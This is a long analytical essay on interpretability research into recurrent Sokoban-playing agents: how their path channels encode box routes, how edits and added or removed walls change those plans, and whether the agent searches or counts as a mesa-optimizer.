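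Although the case study is titled "making the network take the longer path", it describes which route survived in the channels, not the agent's moves along that route or what the network plans on this level when nothing has been planted. It is therefore stronger evidence about how the network selects a plan than about what the agent does with that plan.

The experiment shows that a planted route can survive without sustained editing. The network recomputes its hidden state on every tick and seems to rely little on the forget gate $f$. When the researchers replaced that gate with its average value at the first tick of every step, performance fell by only 2.7%. The kernels must therefore have kept renewing the long route. They also filled in the squares the researchers had left blank.

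### Why other edited plans disappeared

In most cases on hard levels, the same agent dropped a worse plan once the editing stopped. The edits differed in several ways:

| Edit | Squares written | When | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction on hard levels | The box's current square | Repeatedly during play | Usually dropped |
| Winding box route, nearly empty level | Arrows for the winding route | First four steps | Dropped on the fifth step |
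| One of two equal agent paths | Arrows along that path | First step only | Kept |
| Long box route beside a short one | 11 of 13 squares | Before the first tick | Kept |

How much of the route the researchers wrote probably matters. In the middle of a planted route, the forward kernels renew each arrow from the square before it, and the backward kernels renew it from the square after. A single edited arrow isn't renewed this way, and the extension kernels keep passing the old plan back into its square from the neighbouring ones. This suggests how leftover arrows could cause some of the failures on hard levels, as Taufeeque and colleagues suspected.

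Timing may also matter, because the two routes were planted in a starting state that contained no plan, whereas most edits on hard levels had to displace a route the network had already completed. The winner-takes-all mechanism would protect that completed route against a new arrow, just as it protected the planted one against its rival. If so, one edit could last and another fail without the network evaluating either plan.

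Timing cannot explain the result in the nearly empty level, because the edits there began on the first step. The stronger straight kernels are a better explanation, since a straighter route can start from almost any square in open space. The level with the planted routes had only two ways to the target.

The long route beat a short one that the researchers had also planted and left two squares from completion. They did not test planting only the long route and letting the network find the short one itself, which would be closer to what happened on the nearly empty level. In that test, the long route would have only two squares left to fill, so it should still connect first and, on the group's account, win.

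A test of timing would use the same level but first give the network several thinking steps to settle on the 7-square route. The researchers would then write in 11 squares of the long route once and let the network continue. If the long route disappeared, its earlier survival would have depended on the empty starting state. If it replaced the short route, writing in most of a route would be enough to overturn a settled plan.

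## When a wall blocks or opens a route

The edits described so far changed the network's plan while the board stayed the same. Bush and colleagues also added or removed a wall a few steps into a level, without editing the network, and decoded the box plan to see whether it changed to suit the new board.

Their agent had never encountered a change in the walls during training, because walls in a Boxoban level do not move. Unlike an edit, a new wall is in the network's input at every tick from the moment it appears, while the old plan remains only in the recurrent state.

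### A wall across the planned route

Bush and colleagues published five examples in which a wall appeared after the first step and blocked the route the network had planned for one box. In all five, the decoded plan changed over the following steps to a route around the wall. One plan to push a box straight down became left, down and right, and another became right, down, left and up.

This invented level shows a change of the first kind:

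```
before        after
#######       #######
#  @  #       #  @  #
#  B  #       #  B  #
#     #       #  #  #
#     #       #     #
#  T  #       #  T  #
#######       #######
```

Before the wall appears, three pushes down solve the level. Afterwards, the quickest solution takes 11 moves, five of them pushes:

```
box plan before      box plan after
-  -  -  -  -        -  -  -  -  -
-  -  D  -  -        -  D  L  -  -
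-  -  D  -  -        -  D  #  -  -
-  -  D  -  -        -  D  -  -  -
-  -  -  -  -        -  R  -  -  -
```

The wall also prevents some pushes on squares it does not cover. The agent could push the box left, down twice and then right, which would put it directly above the target, but to push it down from there, the agent would have to stand where the wall now is. A good new plan therefore has to get the box to the bottom row before pushing it right.

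The five examples show that the network can reroute a box around a new wall, but not how often it does so. Bush and colleagues built the levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, chose which ones to publish, and reported no success rate. The examples show box plans, each decoded from a single layer, but not the agent's later moves. In at least four of them, the new route leads to the same target as the old one.

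Rerouting may have been easier because the wall appeared early. After a single step, the agent has hardly moved any boxes, so most alternative routes are still open. A wall that appeared later might leave the box in a deadlock, with no route for the network to find.

It is also unclear how much of the old plan the network has to remove. A network that replanned from scratch at every move would have no old plan to erase. This agent carries its plan from step to step, but the pictures do not show whether the old route slows down the new one. One could measure this by running the same level twice, once with the wall there from the start and once with it added later. If the new route took more ticks to form in the second case, the extra ticks would be the time needed to clear the old plan.

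### A shorter route opens

Removing a wall had less consistent effects. In each of another five examples, Bush and colleagues removed a wall so that a shorter route opened for one box. The decoded plan switched to the shorter route in three of them:

| Wall disappeared after | Old route | New route | Plan switched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Up, right, down | Right | Yes |
| Step 1 | Around the wall | Down | Yes |
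| Step 2 | Left, up, right | Right, up | Yes |
| Step 2 | Up and around the wall | A shorter route | No |
| Step 3 | Right, up, left, down | Left, up | No |

Bush and colleagues conjecture that the network treats some routes as "completed" and does not search them again, and so misses a shortcut that opens later.

The table partly fits this idea. The network switched in both levels where the wall disappeared after the first step, in one of the two where it disappeared after the second, and not in the level where it disappeared after the third. A later change gives the network more time to finish its first route. But in both levels with the earliest change, the missing wall also opened a perfectly straight route, and straight routes may be easier for this network to build. Five levels are too few to separate the two explanations.

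The later changes also left less time for a response, because the pictures cover only the first six steps. They show five steps after the earliest changes but three after the latest. In the last level, the network may have needed longer. That is less likely to explain the other failure, because the plan in the level above it in the table switched within the same four steps.

Missing a shortcut hurts the agent's performance much less than missing a new wall. With a discount rate of 0.97, ignoring a shortcut that would save four moves makes finishing the level worth about 11% less, while ignoring a wall may prevent the agent from ever finishing. The agent could not have learned this difference directly, since walls never appeared or disappeared during training, but a network could do well in training without ever revisiting a route that works.

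A finished route can still disappear, however. Bush and colleagues also gave the network levels with boxes and targets but no agent. It still planned routes between them, but in some of these levels the whole plan vanished after many steps, and the researchers have no explanation for this. These levels are very unlike ordinary play, but the result suggests that whatever keeps a completed route in place can fail even when no better route has appeared.

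### How a wall erases a route

Taufeeque and colleagues found a mechanism in the FAR.AI agent that could explain how a blocked route disappears. Walls produce negative values in the path channels, and the plan extension kernels, which normally lengthen a route, carry these values back along it.

The negative values come mainly from the gate $o$, which lies between −1 and 1 in this network and so can change a value's sign. In a standard LSTM, this gate lies between 0 and 1 and can only weaken a value. The hidden state is $o \odot \tanh(c')$, so if $\tanh(c')$ is 0.6 on a square, $o = 0.9$ gives a hidden state of 0.54 and $o = -0.9$ gives −0.54. The same stored value can support a route or count against it, depending on the gate.

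The extension kernels pass on negative values just as they pass on positive ones. Forward kernels carry them towards the target, and backward kernels carry them towards the box. In an invented example, a route of three squares in a box-right channel has a wall at its left end. The wall's value stays at −1, and at each update the value of every square on the route becomes the average of its own value and that of the square to its left.

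| Update | Wall | First square | Second square | Third square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.94 | −0.63 | 0 |

The route disappears one square at a time, starting at the wall. In the real network, the squares also receive positive values from the rest of the route, so whether the route survives depends on which influence is stronger.

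### From D3 back to D1

Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrate this on a 20×20 level with three decision points, which they label D1, D2 and D3. The sketch below simplifies the layout. The symbols `<` and `^` show the direction in which the search grows from the target:

```
3 < < < < 2
          ^
B < < < < 1
          ^
          T
```

The network searches backwards, so the pushes are in the opposite direction to the search. It activates the box-down channel where the search moves up the board, and the box-right channel where the search moves left.

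1. The search from the target reaches D1, where it can continue up or turn left. Because the straight kernels are stronger, the box-down channel wins on that square and suppresses the box-right channel.
2. The search continues up to D2 and meets a wall. It turns into the box-right channel and runs on until it meets another wall at D3.
3. At D3, the gate $o$ becomes strongly negative, which makes the box-right channel negative there too. The forward kernels carry this negative activity back towards D2.
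4. The box-down activity at D1 weakens and no longer suppresses the box-right channel. The search takes the left turn and connects with the segment growing from the box.

The negative activity at D3 is visible at the second tick of the sixth step, and the correct route is in place by the second tick of the tenth step, 12 ticks later.

The wall at D2 blocked the way straight ahead but did not stop the search, because the route could still turn there. At D3, the route could not continue in any direction. So a wall in front of a route does not always erase it, which is useful because many good routes run up to a wall and turn.

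The negative activity also has to pass the corner at D2, where the route changes from one channel to another. Taufeeque and colleagues do not trace this step. The kernels that turn a route could plausibly carry negative activity as well as positive, but the box-down activity might also weaken just because the squares beyond it no longer support it.

A conventional search program would keep a list of the choices it had tried and return to D1 by crossing off the branch that led to D3. The FAR.AI network seems to have no such list. It avoids the dead end only while the wall keeps supplying negative activity and the kernels keep spreading it. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a simpler maze-solving network that appears to work in much the same way, marking dead ends as negative and spreading that mark back to the nearest junction.

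### Planning through the wall

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the negative activity causes the search to backtrack by replacing the values on the wall squares near D3 with their absolute values, so that −0.8, for example, became 0.8. The network then kept the branch, and its plan went straight through the wall.

The board had not changed, and the encoder still received an accurate picture of the wall at every tick. That input was therefore not enough to stop the route. The wall also had to be represented as negative activity in the path channel.

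In their conference slides, Taufeeque and colleagues say that the edit "makes the agent ignore the wall". They show a plan in the box-right channel, not a sequence of moves. The agent could not have carried out such a plan, because the game does not let a box enter a wall.

The edit removes the negative value and replaces it with a positive one, which can support a route by itself. In the invented example above, if the wall's value changes from −1 to 1, all three squares stay at 1 indefinitely. If it changes to 0, the first square falls to 0.5 after one update and to 0.25 after two. Some of the effect at D3 could therefore come from the added support. Setting the wall's value to zero would be a cleaner test of whether the negative activity is necessary.

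Taufeeque and colleagues tried the same edit on a larger scale. They collected cases from 512 levels in which the activity on a planned square fell by more than half in one step, after a neighbouring square's value in the path channel had been negative. They made the neighbour's value positive and counted the edit as a success if the activity on the planned square no longer fell.

| Channels | Cases in which the edit prevented the fall (%) |
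|---|---|
| Long-term | 85.1 ± 5.0 |
| Short-term | 48.9 ± 3.3 |

If these are ordinary 95% intervals for independent cases, their widths correspond to about 200 long-term cases and 900 short-term ones, so the result comes from many more cases than the single 20×20 level. The channel in that level was a long-term one, and the edit worked better on those.

Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the gap to negative values having more uses in the short-term channels. The long-term channels hold pushes that are still far off, and a fall there usually means that the network is abandoning a route. In the short-term channels, negative values also help select one direction over the others on the same square and help prevent deadlocks. Changing a neighbouring square would not stop a fall that had one of these other causes, so the researchers expect the short-term score to rise if such cases are left out.

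Their explanation implies that a large share of the short-term cases were not really pruning. Suppose the edit works in 85.1% of true pruning cases in both groups and never works otherwise. Then about 57% of the short-term cases would be true pruning (48.9 divided by 85.1), and the other 43% would have another cause.

Ordinary pushes could account for some of that 43%. Each push erases the arrow on the box's old square. If the agent pushes the box again, the next arrow disappears in the same way, beside a square that may already be negative. This would look like pruning under the selection rule, but changing the neighbour would not prevent it. Taufeeque and colleagues do not mention excluding such cases. Excluding squares the agent had just stepped onto would show how much these pushes contribute.

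The 85.1% measures how often negative activity in one square weakens the next, whatever the source of that activity. A box, a target or the agent can produce it, as well as a wall. The test began with squares that already had a negative neighbour, so it excludes routes that disappeared without one, and the figure is not the share of all abandoned routes that this mechanism explains. The concern about adding positive support applies here as well.

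Taufeeque and colleagues did not repeat the pruning test on their four other networks, so the causal evidence comes only from the original one.

### Stronger kernels on larger boards

Both kinds of activity have to travel and should fade with distance. Taufeeque and colleagues found that adding thinking steps, however many, did not help on the levels with parallel lanes, or zig-zag levels, that were too large for the network. If time had been the only problem, extra steps should have helped at least a little, so fading is the likelier cause.

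Taufeeque and colleagues saw the same fading on a 40×40 version of the level with D1, D2 and D3. The original network could not extend its plan beyond 10 to 15 squares and failed. After they strengthened the recurrent kernels, the plan reached much further and the network solved the level, with the agent halfway through at step 100.

The amount of strengthening is important. A factor of 1.2 let the network solve large levels, but a factor of 1.4 could leave it stuck on a wrong route. (The main text credits 1.4 with the success on large boards, but the appendix and the caption for the zig-zag level both give 1.2.)

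The earlier invented kernel, which passes on 80% of a square's activity to the next, suggests why the range might be so narrow:

| Factor | Share passed on | Left after 10 squares | Left after 20 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 11% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 0.96 | 66% | 44% |
| 1.4 | 1.12 | Grows | Grows |

At a factor of 1.2, the activity still fades, but slowly enough to cross a large board. At 1.4, each square passes on more than it receives, and the activity grows until it reaches the network's limits. Under the simple rule $x' = \tanh(wx)$, where $x$ is the activity and $w$ is the share that a square passes on, any positive activity eventually dies out if $w$ is 0.96. If $w$ is 1.12, it settles at about 0.54 without further support.

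A wrong route could persist in the same way. With the original weights, a route fades once its support is cut off. If a route can sustain itself, the negative activity from a wall has to overpower it. The stronger kernels amplify that negative activity too, so it may still overpower the route, but a well-established route has an advantage over a signal that has just started to spread. Taufeeque and colleagues did not test this explanation, and a single number cannot fully describe the real kernels.

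The success with 1.2 leaves unclear whether positive or negative activity was too weak before. On the 40×40 board, the segments from the box and the target have further to grow, and the negative activity has further to travel from a dead end back to the last junction. Strengthening the kernels helps with both. Strengthening them only for positive values, or only for negative ones, would show whether the original network failed to build the right route or failed to abandon a wrong one.

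On large boards, a small probe replaces the output head, which adds a source of error unrelated to the plan. On medium levels of the usual size, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the probe chose the same move as the original head only 77.9% of the time. With the probe and before any strengthening, the network solved 64 of 484 levels in which both sides were longer than 10 squares, compared with 221 of 486 levels that were no larger than those in training. These levels, which came from a public collection, also differed in number of boxes and probably in difficulty, so fading is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

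### From one agent to the other

Bush and colleagues tested changing walls but did not look for negative wall activity in their agent. The mechanism comes from a different agent, studied by Taufeeque and colleagues, who did not add or remove walls during play. Using this mechanism to explain the results on changing walls is therefore an inference across two separately trained networks, though both have the same basic design.

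If the mechanism carries over, an added wall should erase the planned route starting from the wall's square. Activity there would turn negative, and the negative activity would spread towards both the box and the target. Once it had weakened the box's first arrow, winner-takes-all would stop suppressing the other directions, and a new route could grow. All five examples of an added wall fit this account.

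The pictures do not test this closely, because they show the plan only once per step. The network makes nine layer updates per step, enough for negative activity to cross most of an 8×8 board. Decoding the plan after every layer update would be more informative. If this is right, a gap should open at the wall and widen in both directions before the new route replaces the old one.

Even then, the probe would not distinguish a square with no planned push from one where the network is actively suppressing a push, because it labels both NEVER. To see the negative activity involved in suppression, researchers would have to find the path channels in Bush and colleagues' agent and read them directly.

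Removing a wall should have a weaker effect than adding one. It eliminates a source of negative activity but doesn't weaken the old route, which still leads to the target. The new route would have to grow from almost nothing, and on the box's square it would have to compete with an arrow already supported by a complete route. Under this mechanism, the network should often miss a shortcut, especially if its first route is already complete.

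This would produce the pattern that Bush and colleagues call a completed route, but the network would have no record that the route is complete. The old route would stay because it keeps suppressing its rivals, as the winning route does in the FAR.AI agent.

The three successful switches are also compatible with this. In two of them, the old route had only one step to become established, and the new one was straight, which the stronger straight kernels would favour. A larger set of levels could vary these two factors separately, for example by opening a straight route late and a winding one early.

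An edit could test whether the network misses a shortcut because the old route suppresses the new one or because the network has stored a record that its plan is complete. In a level where this happens, a researcher could weaken the connections between the two competing directions just after the wall disappears. If suppression alone keeps the new route from appearing, it should now appear beside the old one. If the network has marked the old route as complete and stopped searching, weakening these connections should make no difference.

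The added walls allow a more direct test in the FAR.AI agent. A researcher could put a wall across the agent's planned route during play and set the negative activity on that wall's square to zero. If the plan kept running through the wall, pruning by negative activity would explain why the unedited agent reroutes. If the plan still changed, the network must have another way of responding to a new wall.

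The network probably has another way of rejecting some routes. In one of Bush and colleagues' unedited levels, the agent first plans to push a box up through a corridor. But it cannot get underneath the box to push it, and over the next few steps the plan changes to a longer route that avoids the corridor. No wall blocks the box's path through the corridor, so negative activity at the end of a blocked route does not obviously explain the change. The network has to take into account where the agent can stand, as it would in the small level above if it planned to turn the box just below the new wall.

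## Whether the edits changed a route or an end

When a wall blocked a planned route, the network usually planned another route to the same target. This changed the route but not the end, which is to have every box on a target. An edit to the network could also have changed the assignment of boxes to targets, or the end itself. The table compares the main edits, with the wall changes in the last two rows.

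| Change | How long it lasted | What happened | Route | Assignment | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEVER on the short route, one arrow on the long one | NEVER throughout, arrow until used | Agent usually solved the level the long way | Changed | Not reported | Same in successful runs |
| Missing arrows in Cutoff levels | Until the outer box moved | Agent solved levels it otherwise lost | Changed | Not reported | Same in successful runs |
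| Box direction on hard levels | Repeated, then stopped | Agent often obeyed, then usually found a better plan | Changed for a time | Not reported | Not tested |
| Next box or next target | Repeated attempts with a probe | Agent rarely complied | Not reported | Rarely changed, if at all | Not tested |
| Path and next-action channels | Scored on one move | Agent usually made a different move | Next move changed | Not tested | Not tested |
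| Winding route in a nearly empty level | First four steps | Agent followed it, then dropped it | Changed for a time | Not reported | No sign of change |
| One of two equal agent paths | One-off | Agent kept to it | Changed | Same | Same |
| Two partial routes for one box | One-off | Longer route survived in one version | Changed in the plan | Same | Same |
| Positive values at a wall | Not stated | Plan ran through the wall | Changed in the plan | Same | Same |
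| Wall added, no edit | Permanent | Plan went round it in all five examples | Changed | Same in at least four | Same |
| Wall removed, no edit | Permanent | Plan used the shortcut in three of five examples | Changed in three | Same | Same |

### Runs that solved the level

In both the detour and Cutoff experiments, Bush and colleagues counted a run as a success only if the agent solved the level, so every successful run ended with all the boxes on targets.

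This alone is weak evidence, because the criterion excludes any run in which the agent worked towards something else. The high success rates strengthen it. Even if a changed end caused every failure of the top-layer detour edits, the end would have changed in only 1.2% of runs in Agent-Shortcut levels and 19.4% in Box-Shortcut levels.

The edits also contained too little information to define a new end. Apart from the NEVER vectors, they added only an arrow or two near the start of a solution, and nothing about where a route should finish. The network produced the rest of each route, and its routes finished at targets.

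Bush and colleagues do not report which box ended on which target. In the Box-Shortcut levels, the assignment probably stayed the same, because three boxes started beside targets and swapping them would have taken extra pushes.

### One push fits several explanations

A score for a single redirected push leaves out everything the agent does afterwards. In this invented level, suppose the agent plans to push the upper box left onto the left-hand target and take the lower box to the right-hand one:

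```
#######
#@    #
#T B T#
#  B  #
#     #
#######
```

A researcher writes RIGHT on the upper box's square, and the agent pushes that box one square to the right. It could then continue in several ways:

| What the agent does next | What the edit changed |
|---|---|
| Walks round the upper box and pushes it back to the left-hand target | Route |
| Pushes the upper box onto the right-hand target and takes the lower box to the left-hand one | Route and assignment |
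| Pushes the upper box onto the right-hand target, then up into the corner, and leaves it there | Possibly the end |

A test that stops after the first push would count all three as the same success. The edit might also have changed only that move and left the plan unchanged, as an edit to the next-action channels can.

The best-case score on hard levels is even less suited to detecting a changed end. Taufeeque and colleagues counted an edit as a success on this measure only if the push did not cause a "naive deadlock". This rule excludes pushes into a corner, which would be the most obvious sign that the agent was no longer planning to put the box on a target.

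The agent's play after the editing stopped is better evidence. The agent usually replaced its plan with one that was better for solving the level. This suggests that it kept its original end despite the edit, though the group did not test for a different one.

### Trying to choose the next box or target

Two other probes from the FAR.AI group came closer to editing an assignment. The next-box probe marks the square of the box that the agent will move next. The next-target probe marks the square of the target that will receive a box next. Taufeeque and colleagues trained both on hard levels, then used them to edit the network:

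| Probe | Prediction (F1) | Average steering (%) | Best-case steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

Both probes predict much better than chance. A random guess among four empty targets would be right a quarter of the time, giving an F1 of 25. The next-box probe has a slightly higher F1 than the agent-direction probe. But the edits rarely had the intended effect, even at the strength that worked best for each probe.

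The best-case scores are almost three times the averages. If each case had three alternatives, as with the direction edits, then when any alternative worked, nearly always only one did. For next-box edits, for example, the average would mean 16.5 successes per 100 cases, spread over 15.1 of those cases.

An edit of this kind can succeed without changing the assignment of boxes to targets. Suppose the agent plans to take box 1 to target X and then box 2 to target Y. If an edit makes Y the next target, the agent could move box 2 there first, which changes only the order. To show that the assignment changed, a researcher would have to track each box to its final target.

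One possible explanation for why the edits steered the agent poorly is that the probes detect a by-product of the plan. If the agent's planned path leads to a particular box, a probe can use the end of that path to predict the next box. Changing the probe's output would then leave the path in place, and the agent would still follow it.

As with the direction edits, the arrows for the old plan remained on the rest of the board. Assigning a box to a new target usually requires a new route for that box, and often a new target for another box.

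Some of the requested changes may have been impossible or harmful. A box against a wall may be able to reach only one target, and moving another box first may block a corridor. The published averages do not separate these cases from those where the agent could have complied safely.

The network may also have no separate record of the assignment, since following the arrows from a box already leads to a target. In that case, a researcher could change the assignment only by rewriting the routes. *Path Channels* gives a small hint of a separate record in its informal notes, which say that one top-layer channel for upward box pushes sometimes also marks the next target.

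How the network chooses the next box is one of the least understood aspects of its behaviour. The agent sometimes moves one box part of the way, works on a second and returns to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that their account of the algorithm does not explain how or when the network switches boxes, so edits made with the next-box probe may have targeted the wrong part of the network.

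### Reassignment without an edit

Even without edits, the network can change which target it assigns to a box. Bush and colleagues published five hand-built levels in which the decoded plan first sent two boxes to the same target and later sent one of them elsewhere.

In one of these levels, the plan sends both the upper-left and lower-left boxes to the left-most target during the first three ticks. The upper-left box cannot reach any other target. Over the next two ticks, the plan changes to send the lower-left box to a target near the top right. In another level, two boxes share the lower-right target after the third tick, and at the fourth tick the network redirects the one that has an alternative. The other three changes happen over several steps of play.

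Bush and colleagues take this as evidence that the network predicts the consequences of its plans, including that a box on a target leaves no room for another. The two levels just described fit this well, because the box with no alternative keeps its target in both. But if the network dropped one of the two routes at random, it would keep the right one in both levels a quarter of the time. A count of how often it keeps the right route over many levels would be much stronger evidence.

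The winner-takes-all mechanism in the FAR.AI agent doesn't obviously explain these changes. It makes different directions compete on the same square. If one box approaches a target from the left and another from below, their last arrows are on different squares, so those arrows need not compete. The network needs another way to detect that both routes end at the same target.

Whatever that process is, it sometimes fails, as on the medium-difficulty level where the FAR.AI agent keeps alternating two boxes on the same target. Pushing a box on and off a target earns nothing overall and incurs a penalty at every step, so an agent that compared long-term rewards correctly would stop.

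Because the network makes these reassignments to give every box a target, a new assignment after an edit would be weak evidence of a new end. Showing a new end would require the agent to keep working towards something other than a solved level, even after an obstacle forced it to change its route or use another box.

### Channels that mark the targets

The channels that mark target positions are the natural place to try to edit the end the agent pursues. A researcher could write a target mark on an ordinary floor square and see whether the agent pushes a box there.

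In their earlier paper, Taufeeque and colleagues found a top-layer channel that marks the targets with an F1 of 97.8. Another is close to a list of what the agent still has to do, because it marks unsolved boxes and targets with an F1 of 92.8. Its negative values mark solved targets with an F1 of 93.0.

The three main papers on these agents report no edit that moves a target mark. *Path Channels* briefly describes the closest experiment, which removed a middle-layer channel that responds to targets, boxes and the agent's future positions. Removing the channel changed what happened in 18 of 20 levels, but because it responds to all three, the effect can't be attributed to the targets.

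In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer, Sharma and colleagues edited target channels in a simpler game. They found 11 channels that track the goal's position in a maze, and by changing them, they could partly control where the agent went.

In Sokoban, the same kind of edit would be harder to make last. The encoded board enters every layer at every tick, and it shows the real targets. The current board alone predicts the activity of the target, box and agent position channels with an average correlation of 71%, and adding future moves raises this only to 77%. Adding future moves improves the prediction far more for the box-movement channels. The network can therefore rebuild a target mark from the board much more easily than a plan.

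A rough model shows what this would do to a false mark. Let $m$ be the mark on a square, $b$ the value that the board supports there, and $r$ the share of the old mark that survives a tick:

$$m' = r\,m + (1-r)\,b$$

On an ordinary floor square, $b = 0$, so the board does not renew a false target mark. If $r$ is 0.5, 12.5% of the mark remains after the three ticks of one move, and less than 2% after two moves. An arrow in the middle of a route can last much longer because the extension kernels renew it from the squares on either side.

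A sustained edit would solve only part of this problem, because the encoder also starts short route segments beside the real targets without using the target channels. The real target would therefore keep attracting routes unless the researcher also cancelled its signal, probably in more than one layer.

A one-off edit could still have a lasting effect if the false mark started a route that grew back to a box before the mark faded. The extension kernels could then maintain that route without the mark, as they did with the planted routes. The agent would push a box to an ordinary square that the network no longer marked as a target, so the edit would have left behind a route without creating a new end.

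Even a lasting mark would not necessarily change the end. If the network registers a floor square as a target, taking a box there still serves the end of putting boxes on targets, but the edit has made the network represent the board incorrectly. To change the end in a stricter sense, an edit would have to make the network plan to take a box to a square that it still registered as ordinary floor.

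The top-layer target channel also has weaker negative values on squares that boxes will cross, and *Path Channels* counts it among the channels that combine path information. An edit to this channel could therefore change the plan directly, as well as the target.

### Does the agent search?

The researchers disagree about what kind of system produces these plans. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent plans by evaluative search. They define planning as forming possible plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and letting those evaluations influence actions.

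Besides the five reassignments, they show five levels in which the network first plans a route that cannot work and then replaces it. Some of these changes need little foresight, because a local rule could erase a route that runs into an obstacle and let another grow, without comparing where the two lead.

The level in which the first route would cut the agent off from another box and its target is harder to explain this way, because the network has to account for what the push would do elsewhere on the board. This is better evidence that the network evaluates consequences, though it is a selected example from a handmade level.

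In their earlier paper, Taufeeque and colleagues define search more strictly, as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. They conclude, with low confidence, that the agent does not do this.

The network's output head estimates value, the reward still to come. As part of their evidence, the group trained linear probes to predict this estimate from the activations. A probe on the whole grid explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variance in the estimate, depending on the layer. A probe on one square at a time explained only 41.0% to 79.2%, and the group saw no sign that its predictions differed between plans.

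The whole-grid probe can do well without reading any comparison between plans. A probe still explained 95.2% to 99.5% of the variance when each channel was first averaged over the board. Taufeeque and colleagues think these probes indirectly count the squares the agent will step on. This would work because the number of remaining moves largely determines the reward. With one box left to place, the return measured at the start is about 7.5 if the agent finishes in 10 moves and about 4.6 if it finishes in 20.

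But this probe was not well suited to finding the values of rival plans, because its training label was a single number for the agent's current situation rather than a score for each route. If the network stored a separate value for a plan it later rejected, that value might be only weakly related to the label. The failure to find such values is therefore only weak evidence that they do not exist.

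The group compared the agent with A\*, a standard search algorithm that explores positions in order of their estimated total cost. The number of thinking steps the agent needed to solve a level did not track the number of positions A\* explored. The agent is therefore unlikely to work like A\*, but many other kinds of search remain possible. The network extends routes from several boxes and targets at once, so a level with many positions need not take it many ticks.

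Extra thinking steps helped more on levels with longer optimal solutions. This is consistent with the network building long routes piece by piece, whether or not it compares routes.

The later work on path channels brings the two views closer by showing that the network can briefly hold rival plans, select between them, and reject a route that reaches a dead end. This is search in a loose sense, and it meets much of the definition that Bush and colleagues use.

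However, the planted routes are evidence against the network meeting the stricter definition. When it took the longer route, the network selected a plan, but not the one with the higher expected reward.

### A learned value function?

In *Path Channels*, Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. They say their work answers "in the affirmative" the question of whether such agents exist, citing the network's planning process and a learned value function.

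They compare the path channels to a Q function, which gives the expected future reward for taking a given action in a given situation. In their account, a box-right channel's activity on a square resembles a score for pushing a box right from there. The extension kernels would then pass reward information along a route, and winner-takes-all would pick the push with the highest score.

The experiments partly support this comparison. Making the values at a wall positive kept a blocked route in the plan, so the sign of the activity affects whether a route stays in the plan. Cutting the connections between two directions left both routes active, so the relative strength of the routes normally determines the choice.

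The activity is a poor estimate of reward, though. The longer planted route had the stronger activity and won, so stronger activity does not reliably indicate a better route. The down channel's built-in advantage over the right channel is also unrelated to reward. The activity does fade as a new route grows, which looks a little like a discount on distant rewards.

It may be more accurate to say that the activity measures how well the rest of the network supports a route. The same activity represents the plan and determines how long it survives and which route prevails. A separate value function could give a plan a low score without erasing it, but the group has not found one that does this.

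Whether the agent is a mesa-optimizer depends partly on the definition. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced the term and requires a system to search for options that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. The FAR.AI agent clearly builds and selects plans internally, so it fits a looser definition based on internal planning. It is less clear that the agent represents an objective separately from the procedure that produces its routes.

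Bush and colleagues also describe the agent as having a goal of connecting boxes to targets. This behaviour is not limited to the exact levels the network trained on. They found that the agent still connects boxes to targets in levels with five or six boxes, although all its training levels had four. It even plans routes on boards that contain no agent, where it cannot move anything.

A fixed procedure could produce the same results. If the network always starts arrows beside boxes and targets and extends them until they meet, it will also connect extra boxes and draw routes on boards where no one can follow them. It would not need to represent the goal these routes serve.

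Editing the end that the network plans for could help distinguish a represented goal from a fixed procedure. Suppose researchers changed that end without changing how the network builds routes, and the agent then found new ways around obstacles to reach the new end. The case for a separate objective would be much stronger. The edits in these papers instead changed routes or single moves, or tried to change which box or target came next.

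## Testing an edited plan against a new wall or box

To find out whether an edit changed what the agent is trying to achieve, researchers would have to block the edited plan and see what the agent does next. The three main papers edit plans and change walls, but none appears to report an experiment that combines the two. The test described here is therefore a proposal with untested predictions.

### One box and three openings

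The FAR.AI agent suits this test because researchers can write a whole route into its path channels, and a route written this way has already persisted there without further edits. The level below has one box instead of the usual four. Taufeeque and colleagues also use custom levels with other numbers of boxes to isolate a mechanism.

```
start             after four moves
##########        ##########
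#@       #        #        #
# B      #        #   @B   #
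## ## # ##        ## #### ##
#        #        #        #
#   T    #        #   T    #
##########        ##########
```

The box can reach the target through any of the three openings in the middle wall. In the board on the right, the agent has stepped down and pushed the box right three times, and there is a new wall in the middle opening.

| Route | Opening | Pushes | Moves from the start | Moves left once the wall appears |
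|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Left | 5 | 8 | 16 |
| Long | Middle | 7 | 12 | Blocked |
| Longest | Right | 11 | 16 | 12 |

The test would go like this:

1. Before the first tick, the researchers write the seven arrows of the long route into the box channels. They make no further edits.
2. They give the network five thinking steps and read the path channels after each tick.
3. They let the agent move freely.
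4. After the fourth move, they put the wall in the middle opening and keep recording until the agent solves the level or reaches a limit of 120 steps.

The planted arrows are:

```
-  -  -  -  -  -  -  -
-  R  R  R  D  -  -  -
#  -  #  #  D  #  -  #
-  -  -  -  D  -  -  -
-  -  -  -  L  -  -  -
```

The thinking steps make the test harder to pass because the edit has to last longer. After the first push to the right, the long route takes 10 more moves and going back to the short one takes 14, so even an unedited agent should continue on the long route. The edit therefore has to influence the agent before that push. Without thinking steps, it would need to last only a few ticks.

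### What each hypothesis predicts

| Hypothesis | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The edit has faded | Take the short route from the start |
| The agent executes a fixed plan | Walk round above the box and keep pushing it down against the wall |
| The edit changed the route but not the end | Take the box to the target through another opening, most likely the right one |
| The edit changed the end | Take the box somewhere else and leave it there, although it could still reach the target |

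The wall has to appear late for these predictions to differ. If it appeared before the first push, the short route would be the quickest one open. An agent that had kept the long plan until then and replanned sensibly would make the same moves as an agent whose edit had faded.

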